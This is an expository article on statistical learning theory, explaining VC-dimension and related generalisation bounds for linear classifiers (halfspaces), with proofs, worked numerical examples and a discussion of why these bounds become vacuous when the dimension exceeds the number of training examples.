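# VC-dimension bounds for linear classifiers and why they do not explain generalisation in high dimensions

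## Linear classifiers, test error and what a generalisation bound promises

A linear classifier sorts points into two classes according to which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule fitted to data will also work on new data, analyses these classifiers using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced it around 1970. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension grows in step with the number of input dimensions, and the guarantees based on it become useful only when there are more training examples than dimensions. Yet people routinely train linear classifiers on data with far more dimensions than examples, and many of these classifiers predict well. The theorems are still correct, but it is less clear what they imply about any particular classifier,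 and whether some other quantity explains its success better than the dimension does.

### Halfspaces

Suppose a spam filter looks at two numbers for each email: how many exclamation marks it contains and how many links. Every email is then a point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ in the plane. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant, and looks at the sign of the result:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x + b), \qquad w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d .$$

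With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -2$, an email with two exclamation marks and three links scores $1.2 + 2.4 - 2 = 1.6$, which is positive, so the label is +1 (spam). An email with one of each scores $-0.6$ and gets the label −1. The boundary is the line $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 2$, and $w$ is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the spam side. In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and in $d$ dimensions it is a hyperplane. The classifier is usually called a *halfspace* because its boundary cuts the space in two.

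A halfspace with $b = 0$ is *homogeneous*, meaning that its boundary passes through the origin. Restricting to homogeneous halfspaces loses little generality, because appending a constant 1 to every input turns any halfspace in $d$ dimensions into a homogeneous one in $d+1$, with $b$ as the extra weight.

Two dimensions is unrealistically few. A common way to represent a text is to give each word in a dictionary its own coordinate, which is 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if not. English has more than 100,000 distinct words, so $d$ can exceed 100,000 while the number $n$ of hand-labelled emails is a few thousand.

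### Training error, test error and the gap

In the standard model, labelled points $(x, y)$, with $y$ equal to +1 or −1, come from a probability distribution $D$ that the learner does not know. The learner sees only a training sample $S$ of $n$ pairs, drawn independently from $D$. Future points come from the same $D$, so the results below do not apply if spammers change their habits after the filter is trained.

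A classifier $h$ has two error rates. The training error is the fraction of the sample that it gets wrong, and the error on new data is the probability that it gets a fresh draw wrong:

$$\mathrm{err}_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of training examples that } h \text{ mislabels}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y].$$

We can compute $\mathrm{err}_S$ from the sample, but computing $\mathrm{err}_D$ requires knowing $D$. We can estimate $\mathrm{err}_D$ by setting some labelled examples aside and scoring the finished classifier on them, which gives the *test error*. The *generalisation gap* is $\mathrm{err}_D(h) - \mathrm{err}_S(h)$.

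The gap between training error and test error can be large. Suppose a rule stores the training set, repeats the stored label for any point it has seen, and answers −1 for everything else. If the inputs are continuous, so that no point recurs, and half of all points have the label +1, this rule has training error 0 and test error 1/2. A generalisation bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, the gap is at most a given number.

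### One classifier fixed in advance, and one chosen afterwards

Suppose first that someone writes down a classifier before collecting any data. Each training example is then an independent trial in which the classifier errs with probability $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$, and the training error is the average of $n$ such trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, limits how far the average strays from its mean:

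$$\Pr\big[\,|\mathrm{err}_S(h) - \mathrm{err}_D(h)| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the right-hand side is about 0.013, so the training error lies within five percentage points of the true error in more than 98 samples out of 100. The bound does not depend on the dimension $d$.

A learning algorithm uses the sample to choose its classifier, so the argument fails. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, identify the classifier's dependence on the data used to score it as the main difficulty in analysing the gap.

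In an extreme case, the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, so every classifier has error exactly 1/2 on new data. Suppose there are ten training examples and 1,024 classifiers whose predictions on them are also independent coin flips. Each classifier has a 1/1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. An algorithm that picks the classifier with the lowest training error will therefore usually reach a training error of 0, even though its choice is no better than chance on new data. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each classifier considered alone, but not to one selected for its low training error.

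### The union bound and uniform convergence

The repair is to demand that *no* classifier in the class has a misleading training error. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). So for a finite class $H$ containing $|H|$ classifiers,

$$\Pr\big[\,\text{some } h\in H \text{ has } |\mathrm{err}_S(h)-\mathrm{err}_D(h)| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

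Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in $H$ simultaneously,

$$|\mathrm{err}_S(h)-\mathrm{err}_D(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ in the two-feature spam filter can each take one of 100 values, there are a million possible classifiers. To get every gap below 0.05 with probability 95%, the formula requires $n \ge \ln(4\times 10^7)/0.005$, or 3,501 examples. A single classifier fixed in advance would need 738. Searching through a million classifiers therefore requires less than five times as much data, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

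This kind of guarantee, with training error and error on new data close for all classifiers in a class at once, is *uniform convergence*. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set two definitions side by side. The generalisation error of an algorithm is the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the one classifier the algorithm returns has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. The uniform convergence bound is the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

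$$\sup_{h\in H}|\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where the supremum (sup) is the largest value over the class, or the limit of the values if none is largest. Since the returned classifier belongs to $H$, the second number is never smaller than the first. It can be very much larger, if the class contains classifiers with terrible gaps that the algorithm would never return.

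### Vacuous bounds

If the same grid is used in high dimension, with $d$ weights and an offset each taking 100 values, the class has $100^{d+1}$ members and $\ln|H|$ is about $4.6(d+1)$. For $d = 10{,}000$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives a gap of at most 4.8. No gap can exceed 1, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it guarantees nothing beyond what was already known. Nagarajan and Kolter count a bound as non-vacuous when it is below 1. Even a bound slightly under 1 is not much use, because coin-flipping achieves an error of 1/2.

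A classifier with a vacuous bound may still be excellent. The bound is consistent with any test error, so it does not predict that the classifier will fail.

The union bound is even less useful for halfspaces with real-valued weights, because there are infinitely many of them and the sum in the bound diverges. We therefore need a measure of the class's size other than the number of classifiers.

### Realisable and agnostic settings

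The union bound above assumed nothing about where the labels come from. Theorists call that setting *agnostic*. It allows for noisy labels and for a class in which every classifier makes mistakes, and so the learner can only aim to do nearly as well as the best member of the class. Uniform convergence is enough for this. If every gap is at most $\varepsilon/2$ in size, let $\hat h$ be the classifier with the lowest training error and $h^*$ the one with the lowest error on new data. Then

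$$\mathrm{err}_D(\hat h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(\hat h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le \mathrm{err}_S(h^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le \mathrm{err}_D(h^*)+\varepsilon .$$

In the *realisable* setting, some classifier in the class makes no errors at all. The learner can then insist on zero training error, and the argument becomes simpler and stronger. A classifier whose error on new data exceeds $\varepsilon$ gets through $n$ independent examples without a mistake with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Summing over the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits the sample perfectly satisfies

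$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks like $1/n$, whereas the agnostic bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, attributes the difference to the realisable case being an easier task. It only requires ruling out that a bad classifier makes no errors on the training sample, rather than estimating every classifier's error accurately. For the million spam filters, 337 examples bring the error below 0.05 in the realisable case. In the agnostic case, by the argument above, it takes 14,004 examples to come within 0.05 of the best filter's error.

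### Shattering and the VC dimension

Two halfspaces that agree on every point of a sample have the same training error on it, so for many purposes it is enough to count the *labellings* that a class can produce on a finite set of points. A class *shatters* a set of $m$ points if it can produce all $2^m$ labellings of them. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

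Lines in the plane shatter three points that form a triangle, because a line can produce each of the eight possible labellings. In two of these, all the labels agree, and a line with all three points on one side is enough. In each of the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them.

Any four points in the plane have a labelling that no line can separate. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, one such labelling gives +1 to one pair of opposite corners and −1 to the other pair. A line that separated the pairs would have one diagonal entirely on each side, which is impossible because the diagonals cross. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, a labelling that gives it +1 and the others −1 cannot be separated, because any line with the three corners on one side has the interior on that side too. If three of the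 points are in a row, no line can separate a labelling in which the middle one differs from its two neighbours. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and for halfspaces in $d$ dimensions it is $d+1$.

The definition requires only that *some* set of a given size be shattered. Lines cannot shatter three collinear points, but this does not lower their VC dimension, because they can shatter the three corners of a triangle. As Zhao notes, one well-chosen configuration is enough to prove a lower bound on the VC dimension, whereas proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers every configuration.

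The VC dimension is also not a count of classifiers or of adjustable numbers. A million classifiers could shatter up to 19 points, since shattering 19 points takes at least $2^{19}$ classifiers, which is just over half a million. But the million spam filters on the grid cannot shatter more than three points, because they are all lines. The rules $x \mapsto \mathrm{sign}(\sin(ax))$ on the real line have only one adjustable number, $a$, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labels on suitably placed points.

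### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends on the placement of points that allows the most labellings, whether or not the data ever look like that. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates but all lie on one straight line. A hyperplane can cut that line at most once, so halfspaces produce at most $2n$ labellings of $n$ such points, even though the VC dimension of the class is still 10,001.

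*Rademacher complexity* takes the actual distribution into account. Replace the true labels by coin flips $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, find the classifier that agrees with them best, and average over the flips and over samples:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\,\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

A class containing one classifier scores 0, because a fixed rule agrees with coin flips half the time on average. A class that shatters the sample scores 1. A classifier together with its exact opposite scores about 0.08 at $n = 100$. The corresponding theorem, which Kawaguchi and colleagues quote in a form for general losses, becomes for classification error

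$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathfrak{R}_n(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all $h$ in $H$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is still uniform convergence, and for the full class of halfspaces it does not rescue matters. When $d$ exceeds $n$ and the points are in general position, halfspaces can match any coin flips whatever, the complexity is 1, and the bound is vacuous again. To gain anything one must shrink the class, for instance to linear functions with small weights, where the complexity can stay low however large $d$ is.

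### The margin

We can also distinguish halfspaces by how far the sample points lie from their boundaries. When $w$ has length 1, $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the boundary, positive if the halfspace classifies $x$ correctly and negative if it does not. This is the *margin* of the point, written $\gamma$ when it is positive. The margin of a halfspace on a sample is the smallest margin among the sample's points.

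The margin is half the width of the widest empty road between the two classes that has the boundary as its centre line. In the spam example, the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ already have length 1. The email at $(2,3)$ is 1.6 from the boundary and the one at $(1,1)$ is 0.6 from it, so the margin on those two emails is 0.6. The largest possible margin is about 1.12, which is reached when the line crosses the segment between the two emails at its midpoint and at right angles. That line is the *max-margin classifier*. The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the algorithm that finds the max-margin classifier for any sample that a halfspace can separate.

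A margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data, since multiplying all the inputs by ten multiplies every margin by ten. Theorems about margins therefore involve a ratio such as $R/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin and $R$ is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains the data.

### Two different questions

All this machinery can serve two purposes, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from sliding between them.

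One question is whether a class is *learnable whatever the distribution*, meaning that some algorithm, with a sample size that depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence, succeeds for every $D$. The algorithm and sample size are fixed first, and an adversary may then choose $D$. A single $D$ on which they fail is enough to rule out that choice of algorithm and sample size.

The other question, which involves no adversary, is why *one trained classifier did well on one distribution*. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that once the distribution, the sample and the classifier are given, the gap is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the rest of the class. The spam filter with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ belongs to the grid of a million, to the class of all halfspaces, and to the class of all functions. Its error on new email is the same whichever class we consider, but the guarantee we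 can prove by uniform convergence goes from decent for the grid to non-existent for the class of all functions.

They conclude that large classes with small gaps do not contradict the theory. An upper bound has the form "if the complexity is small, the gap is small", so it implies nothing about the gap when the complexity is large. A lower bound shows that a complex class can have a large gap on *some* distribution, and real email need not follow that distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter likewise describe learnability as a strict notion that can fail even when an algorithm generalises well on simple distributions.

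This defence of the theory is sound, but it concedes that the classical bounds leave the success of a particular classifier unexplained. A guarantee alone would not explain it either. Anyone who holds back 738 fresh examples can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the finished classifier and know its error to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, in any number of dimensions, without learning why it succeeds. An explanatory bound should identify a property of the classifier or the data that makes the gap small, and it should change as the gap does. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore require that a bound be small, that it fall with the number of examples at the same rate as the real gap, and that it rise when more of the training labels are randomly flipped.

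Three kinds of evidence bear on whether a bound explains generalisation. Theorems establish what holds for every distribution, or for every distribution with a stated property such as a large margin. Experiments on trained classifiers show how far a bound is from the measured error, but usually not which step of its proof made the bound loose. The third kind comes from artificial distributions simple enough for mathematicians to calculate both the true error and the best possible bound exactly. These can prove that a method of explanation fails in a particular case, but not that real data resemble that case.

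## Upper bounds that hold for every data distribution

Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the union bound to the infinite class of halfspaces by counting labellings instead of classifiers. By using a second sample, they made the proof depend on the class only through the number of labellings. The resulting guarantees hold for every distribution $D$, and they depend on $d$ only because the number of labellings does.

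### Halfspaces shatter d+1 points but never d+2

Let $e_i$ be the unit vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with a 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Halfspaces shatter the $d+1$ points consisting of the origin and $e_1,\dots,e_d$. To see this, let $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_d$ be arbitrary labels, each +1 or −1, and let $w = (y_1,\dots,y_d)$ and $b = y_0/2$. The score $w \cdot x + b$ is $y_0/2$ at the origin, which has the sign of $y_0$. At $e_i$ it is $y_i + y_0/2$, which has the sign of $y_i$ because $|y_0/2| < |y_i|$. A homogeneous halfspace has $b = 0$, so its score at the origin is always 0 and it cannot give the origin an arbitrary label, but the same $w$ still gives the $d$ unit vectors any labels.

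Proving that linear classifiers cannot shatter any set of $d+2$ points is harder, because the argument has to cover every possible placement. By Radon's theorem, any $d+2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

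To prove the theorem, call the points $x_1,\dots,x_{d+2}$ and look for numbers $a_1,\dots,a_{d+2}$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i a_i x_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i a_i = 0 .$$

The condition on the points is $d$ equations, one per coordinate, and the condition on the sum adds one more. A system of $d+1$ such equations in $d+2$ unknowns always has a solution other than zero. Since the $a_i$ add up to zero without all vanishing, some are positive and some negative. Let $P$ be the set of indices with $a_i > 0$, let $N$ be the rest, and let $A$ be the sum of the positive ones. Moving the terms in $N$ to the other side and dividing by $A$ gives

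$$p = \sum_{i\in P}\frac{a_i}{A}\,x_i = \sum_{i\in N}\frac{-a_i}{A}\,x_i .$$

The weights on each side are non-negative and add up to 1, so the point $p$ lies in both convex hulls. For the four corners of a unit square, the solution is $a = 1$ at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and $a = -1$ at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The point $p$ is then the centre of the square, where the diagonals cross.

A halfspace that labels the points in $P$ with +1 and those in $N$ with −1 would score at least 0 on every point of $P$ and below 0 on every point of $N$ (taking the sign of 0 to be +1). The score of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. So $p$ would score at least 0 as an average of points in $P$, and below 0 as an average of points in $N$. This is a contradiction, so no halfspace produces this labelling, and the VC dimension is exactly $d+1$.

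Homogeneous halfspaces in $\mathbb{R}^d$ have VC dimension $d$. The proof of the upper bound no longer needs the condition $\sum a_i = 0$, so it works with $d+1$ points instead of $d+2$. Any $d+1$ points $x_i$ satisfy $\sum a_i x_i = 0$ for some numbers $a_i$, not all zero, and we can flip all the signs if necessary so that at least one $a_i$ is negative. We label the points with $a_i<0$ as −1 and the others as +1. If some $w$ produced these labels, every term $a_i(w\cdot x_i)$ would be at least 0 and at least one would be positive, which is impossible because the terms add up to $w\cdot 0 = 0$.

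Burges (1998) proves in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* that halfspaces shatter a set of points if and only if, with any one point chosen as the origin, the position vectors of the remaining points are linearly independent. This means that none of these vectors is a weighted sum of the others. If the inputs come from a distribution with a density, random samples of up to $d+1$ points satisfy this condition with probability 1. So when $d \ge n-1$, some halfspace fits the $n$ training points perfectly whatever their labels.

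### Beyond the VC dimension, labellings become scarce

Let $\Pi(n)$ be the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any $n$ points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, call this the growth function. Write $v$ for the VC dimension. By definition $\Pi(n) = 2^n$ as long as $n \le v$, and $\Pi(n) < 2^n$ afterwards. That alone would allow a class to miss just one labelling out of $2^n$. The Sauer–Shelah lemma rules this out. For $n \ge v \ge 1$,

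$$\Pi(n) \le \sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{n}{i} \le \left(\frac{en}{v}\right)^{v}.$$

Once $n$ passes $v$, the growth function drops from exponential growth to a polynomial of degree at most $v$.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a short proof of the lemma by induction on the number of points. Let $F$ be the set of labellings that the class produces on $n$ points, and delete one point, $x$. Labellings that differed only at $x$ now merge in pairs, so the size of $F$ is the number of distinct labellings on the remaining $n-1$ points plus the number of merged pairs. The set of distinct labellings still has VC dimension at most $v$. The subset that came from merged pairs has VC dimension at most $v-1$, because if it shattered some set of $k$ points, $F$ would shatter those $k$ points together with $x$. By the induction hypothesis, a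 binomial sum bounds the size of each set, and adding the two sums with Pascal's rule gives the bound for $n$ points.

Several people found the lemma at about the same time. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, traces a version of it to a 1968 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which had a three-page limit and stated it without proof. Their 1971 proof gives a polynomial bound one degree too high, and Sauer published the optimal bound in 1972. Sauer told Bottou that Paul Erdős had raised the question on a visit to Calgary. Sauer had also heard that Perles proved the lemma at Shelah's request, that both forgot about it, and that Shelah then asked Perles to prove it again.

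### Cover's exact count

For halfspaces there is an exact formula, which Thomas Cover published in 1965. Suppose $n$ points in $d$ dimensions are in *general position*, meaning that every subset of at most $d$ of them is linearly independent. The number of labellings that homogeneous halfspaces can produce is then

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Points not in general position have fewer separable labellings, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes.

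*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's derivation. Start with $n$ points and add another, $x$. Some labellings of the old points leave the label of $x$ open, and others force it. The label is open exactly when some halfspace that produces the labelling has $x$ on its boundary, because a slight tilt one way or the other then puts $x$ on either side. The condition $w\cdot x = 0$ takes away one dimension of freedom in choosing $w$, so $C(n,d-1)$ labellings leave the label open. Each of these yields two labellings of the enlarged set and every other one yields a single labelling, so

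$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1),$$

and the formula follows from $C(1,d)=2$. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, reach the same recursion by counting the regions into which $n$ planes cut the space of possible weights, an argument they trace to Schläfli in the nineteenth century.

Allowing an offset $b$ replaces $d$ by $d+1$ in the formula. For example, four points in the plane, no three on a line, have $2(1+3+3) = 14$ separable labellings out of 16.

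Dividing the formula by $2^n$ gives the fraction of labellings that a homogeneous halfspace can produce, which equals the probability that $n-1$ fair coin flips give at most $d-1$ heads. If $n \le d$, there are at most $d-1$ flips, so the fraction is 1. If $n = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ flips, and "at most $d-1$ heads" means fewer heads than tails. This has probability exactly 1/2 because the number of flips is odd, so homogeneous halfspaces can produce exactly half of all labellings of $2d$ points in general position.

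When $d$ is large, the fraction of labellings that a homogeneous halfspace can separate falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $n$ increases through a narrow range around $2d$. For $d = 1{,}000$, a halfspace fails to separate about one labelling in a million at $n = 1{,}800$, and it can separate only about one in 100,000 at $n = 2{,}200$. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that at any fixed ratio $n/d$ above 2, the chance that a random labelling is separable shrinks exponentially with $d$. If points arrive one at a time with random labels, the expected number that a homogeneous halfspace can separate is $2d$, according to *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019).

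This gives a first, informal reason to want more examples than dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, a perfect fit to 900 examples is no evidence that the labels are related to the inputs, because a linear classifier could have fitted any labels perfectly. A perfect fit to 2,200 examples is strong evidence that they are related. Pattern-recognition practitioners drew from Cover's curve the rule of thumb that the number of features should be cut to at most half the sample size before training. The 37steps blog post *Curse of dimensionality* recounts this history and argues that something is wrong with the reasoning. One clear weakness is that the count treats all labellings as equally likely, while real labels are far from random.

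### How a second sample turns the count into a bound

Counting labellings does not immediately bound the gap. Halfspaces that agree on the training sample can differ elsewhere, so $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ can still take infinitely many values. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore replaced $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ with the error on a second sample $S'$, also of size $n$, that exists only in the proof. This technique is called *symmetrisation*.

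Suppose the training sample $S$ is bad, in the sense that some classifier $h$ has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$. Fix that $h$. The second sample is independent of $S$ and so of the choice of $h$, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{S'}(h)$ an honest estimate of $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$. Its variance is at most $1/(4n)$, and by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ with probability at least 1/2, provided $n \ge 2/\varepsilon^2$. Whenever that happens, the errors of $h$ on the two samples differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. It follows that

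$$\Pr\big[\text{some } h \text{ has a gap above } \varepsilon\big] \le 2\Pr\big[\text{some } h \text{ has } |\mathrm{err}_S(h)-\mathrm{err}_{S'}(h)| > \varepsilon/2\big].$$

The right-hand side involves only $2n$ points, so at most $\Pi(2n)$ labellings matter. The next step exploits the fact that the two samples are interchangeable. Pair the $i$-th example of $S$ with the $i$-th example of $S'$, and swap each pair or leave it alone according to a coin flip. This does not alter any probabilities. Now hold the $2n$ examples fixed and let only the coins vary. For one fixed labelling, the difference between the two error rates is an average of $n$ terms with random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that it exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ at no more than $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$. (The swapping is a later simplification that Anthony and Bartlett use. Vapnik and Chervonenkis averaged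 over all reorderings of the $2n$ examples.) The union bound over labellings then gives their theorem:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } h \text{ has a gap above } \varepsilon\big] \le 4\,\Pi(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

If $\Pi(2n)$ grew like $2^{2n}$, the right-hand side would never fall below 1. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds $\Pi(2n)$ by a polynomial in $n$ for fixed $v$, so the exponential factor eventually brings the right-hand side below 1.

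In the realisable setting, Blumer and colleagues replace Hoeffding's inequality with a simpler count. Consider a classifier that makes no mistakes on $S$ although its true error exceeds $\varepsilon$. With probability at least 1/2 it makes at least $\varepsilon n/2$ mistakes on $S'$. Shuffle the two samples together. If there are $m$ mistakes among the $2n$ examples, the chance that all of them land in the second half is at most $2^{-m}$, hence at most $2^{-\varepsilon n/2}$. The probability that some such classifier exists is therefore at most

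$$2\,\Pi(2n)\,2^{-\varepsilon n/2}.$$

As with finite classes, the exponent contains $\varepsilon$ where the agnostic bound has $\varepsilon^2$.

### The rates

Setting the agnostic bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a gap of order $\sqrt{v\ln(n/v)/n}$. The logarithm is an artefact of treating all labellings as unrelated. Many of them differ on only a few points, and so have nearly the same error. Anthony and Bartlett remove the logarithm by *chaining*, which approximates the class through a sequence of finer and finer finite sets. The finer sets contain more elements, but the corrections they contribute are smaller and fluctuate less. The result is the standard agnostic rate: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

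$$|\mathrm{err}_D(h) - \mathrm{err}_S(h)| \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the distribution. For halfspaces $v = d+1$, so the gap is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

When a classifier makes no training errors, the bound of Blumer and colleagues gives an error of order $d\ln(n/d)/n$. Many real classifiers fall between these cases, with a training error of perhaps 1%. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, state a *first-order* bound that covers the whole range. For $n$ at least a constant times $v+\ln(1/\delta)$,

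$$|\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)| \le c\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{err}_S(h)\big(v\ln\frac{e}{\mathrm{err}_S(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta\big)}{n}}+\frac{v\ln\frac nv+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right).$$

With zero training error, the square root vanishes and the realisable rate remains. With a training error of, say, 1/4, the square root dominates once $n$ is much larger than $v$, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{v/n}$. The bound is smaller at low training error because the error rate of a rarely wrong classifier has a small variance, so fewer examples are needed to estimate it accurately. For $v = 11$ and $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring the constant $c$ and the terms in $\delta$, the expression in brackets is about 0.033 at a training error of 25%, 0.015 at 1% and 0.0075 at zero. Kontorovich and Larsen also prove that no better bound of this kind holds for every distribution for halfspaces with an offset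 in two or more dimensions.

### What the bounds say in numbers

To get actual guarantees we need explicit constants. Burges quotes a version from Vapnik's 1995 book: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_D(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{v\big(\ln(2n/v)+1\big)-\ln(\delta/4)}{n}} .$$

If $\delta = 0.05$, then $-\ln(\delta/4) = 4.38$. Halfspaces with ten inputs have $v = 11$. With $n = 10{,}000$, the logarithm $\ln(20{,}000/11)$ is 7.51, the numerator is $11\times 8.51 + 4.38 = 97.9$, and the square root of $97.9/10{,}000$ is 0.099. A filter with 3% training error then has an error of at most about 13% on new data.

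The table repeats the calculation for two larger problems. The middle row uses the dimensions of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, treated as a two-class task such as telling one digit from the rest. The "1971 constants" column uses $4\,\Pi(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$ with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which multiplies the explicit form by $\sqrt 8$. The last column uses the bound of Blumer and colleagues, which applies only to halfspaces that fit the sample perfectly.

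| Inputs $d$ | VC dimension $v$ | Examples $n$ | Explicit form | 1971 constants | No training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 10,000 | 0.099 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 784 | 785 | 60,000 | 0.281 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 10,000 | 1.30 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

With ten inputs, all three bounds are informative, and a perfect fit guarantees an error below 3%. At MNIST's size, with 76 examples per dimension, the theorem still allows a halfspace with no training errors to misclassify 23% of new images. When $d$ equals $n$, all three bounds are vacuous. Burges calculates that at $n = 10{,}000$ the explicit form exceeds 1 once $v/n$ is above 0.37, and concludes that the bound cannot be tight beyond this ratio.

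The theorem therefore requires more data than the phrase "more examples than dimensions" suggests. If $v$ is large enough for the term in $\delta$ to be negligible, the explicit form falls below 1 at 2.7 examples per unit of VC dimension. It falls below 1/2 at about 18 examples per unit, and reaches 0.1 at about 840 and 0.05 at about 4,000. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 in 10,000 dimensions would take about 40 million examples.

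Blumer and colleagues also convert their realisable bound into a sample size. Any algorithm that returns a halfspace consistent with its sample has error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

$$n \ge \max\left(\frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2\delta,\ \frac{8(d+1)}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The bound applies to linear programming and to the perceptron, an early procedure that cycles through the examples and corrects $w$ after each mistake. It guarantees at most 10% error with 95% confidence given 6,180 examples when $d=10$ and 5.6 million when $d = 10{,}000$.

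These figures are large, but counting labellings still improves greatly on counting classifiers, even for some finite classes. When every input coordinate is 0 or 1, as in the dictionary representation of texts, there are $2^d$ possible inputs, so halfspaces define finitely many distinct rules. There are at least $2^{d(d-1)/2}$ of them. The logarithm of their number grows like $d^2$, while the VC dimension grows like $d$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and 10% error in the realisable setting, the union bound over rules requires at least 3.5 million examples and the VC bound about 562,000. Below a few hundred dimensions, the VC bound's larger constants cancel this advantage.

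### Where the dimension enters

The comparison with a second sample and the random swapping do not involve the dimension $d$, so the failure probability for one fixed labelling of the $2n$ points, $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$, does not depend on $d$. The dimension enters only when the union bound multiplies this probability by $\Pi(2n)$.

Cover's formula shows why the product becomes useless around $n = d$. The double sample then contains $2d$ points, and homogeneous halfspaces can produce half of all their labellings, or $2^{2n-1}$. The bound on each labelling's failure probability is at least $2e^{-n/8}$, since $\varepsilon$ cannot usefully exceed 1. The product is therefore far larger than 1, and better constants in the exponent would not bring it below 1 without a different argument.

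The factor $\Pi(2n)$ counts every labelling that any halfspace could give. It does not depend on the true labels, so a task with two tight, widely separated clusters gets the same bound as one with random labels. It also does not depend on the algorithm. Two halfspaces that fit the sample perfectly have the same guarantee, even if one passes midway between the classes and the other grazes the outermost points of one class.

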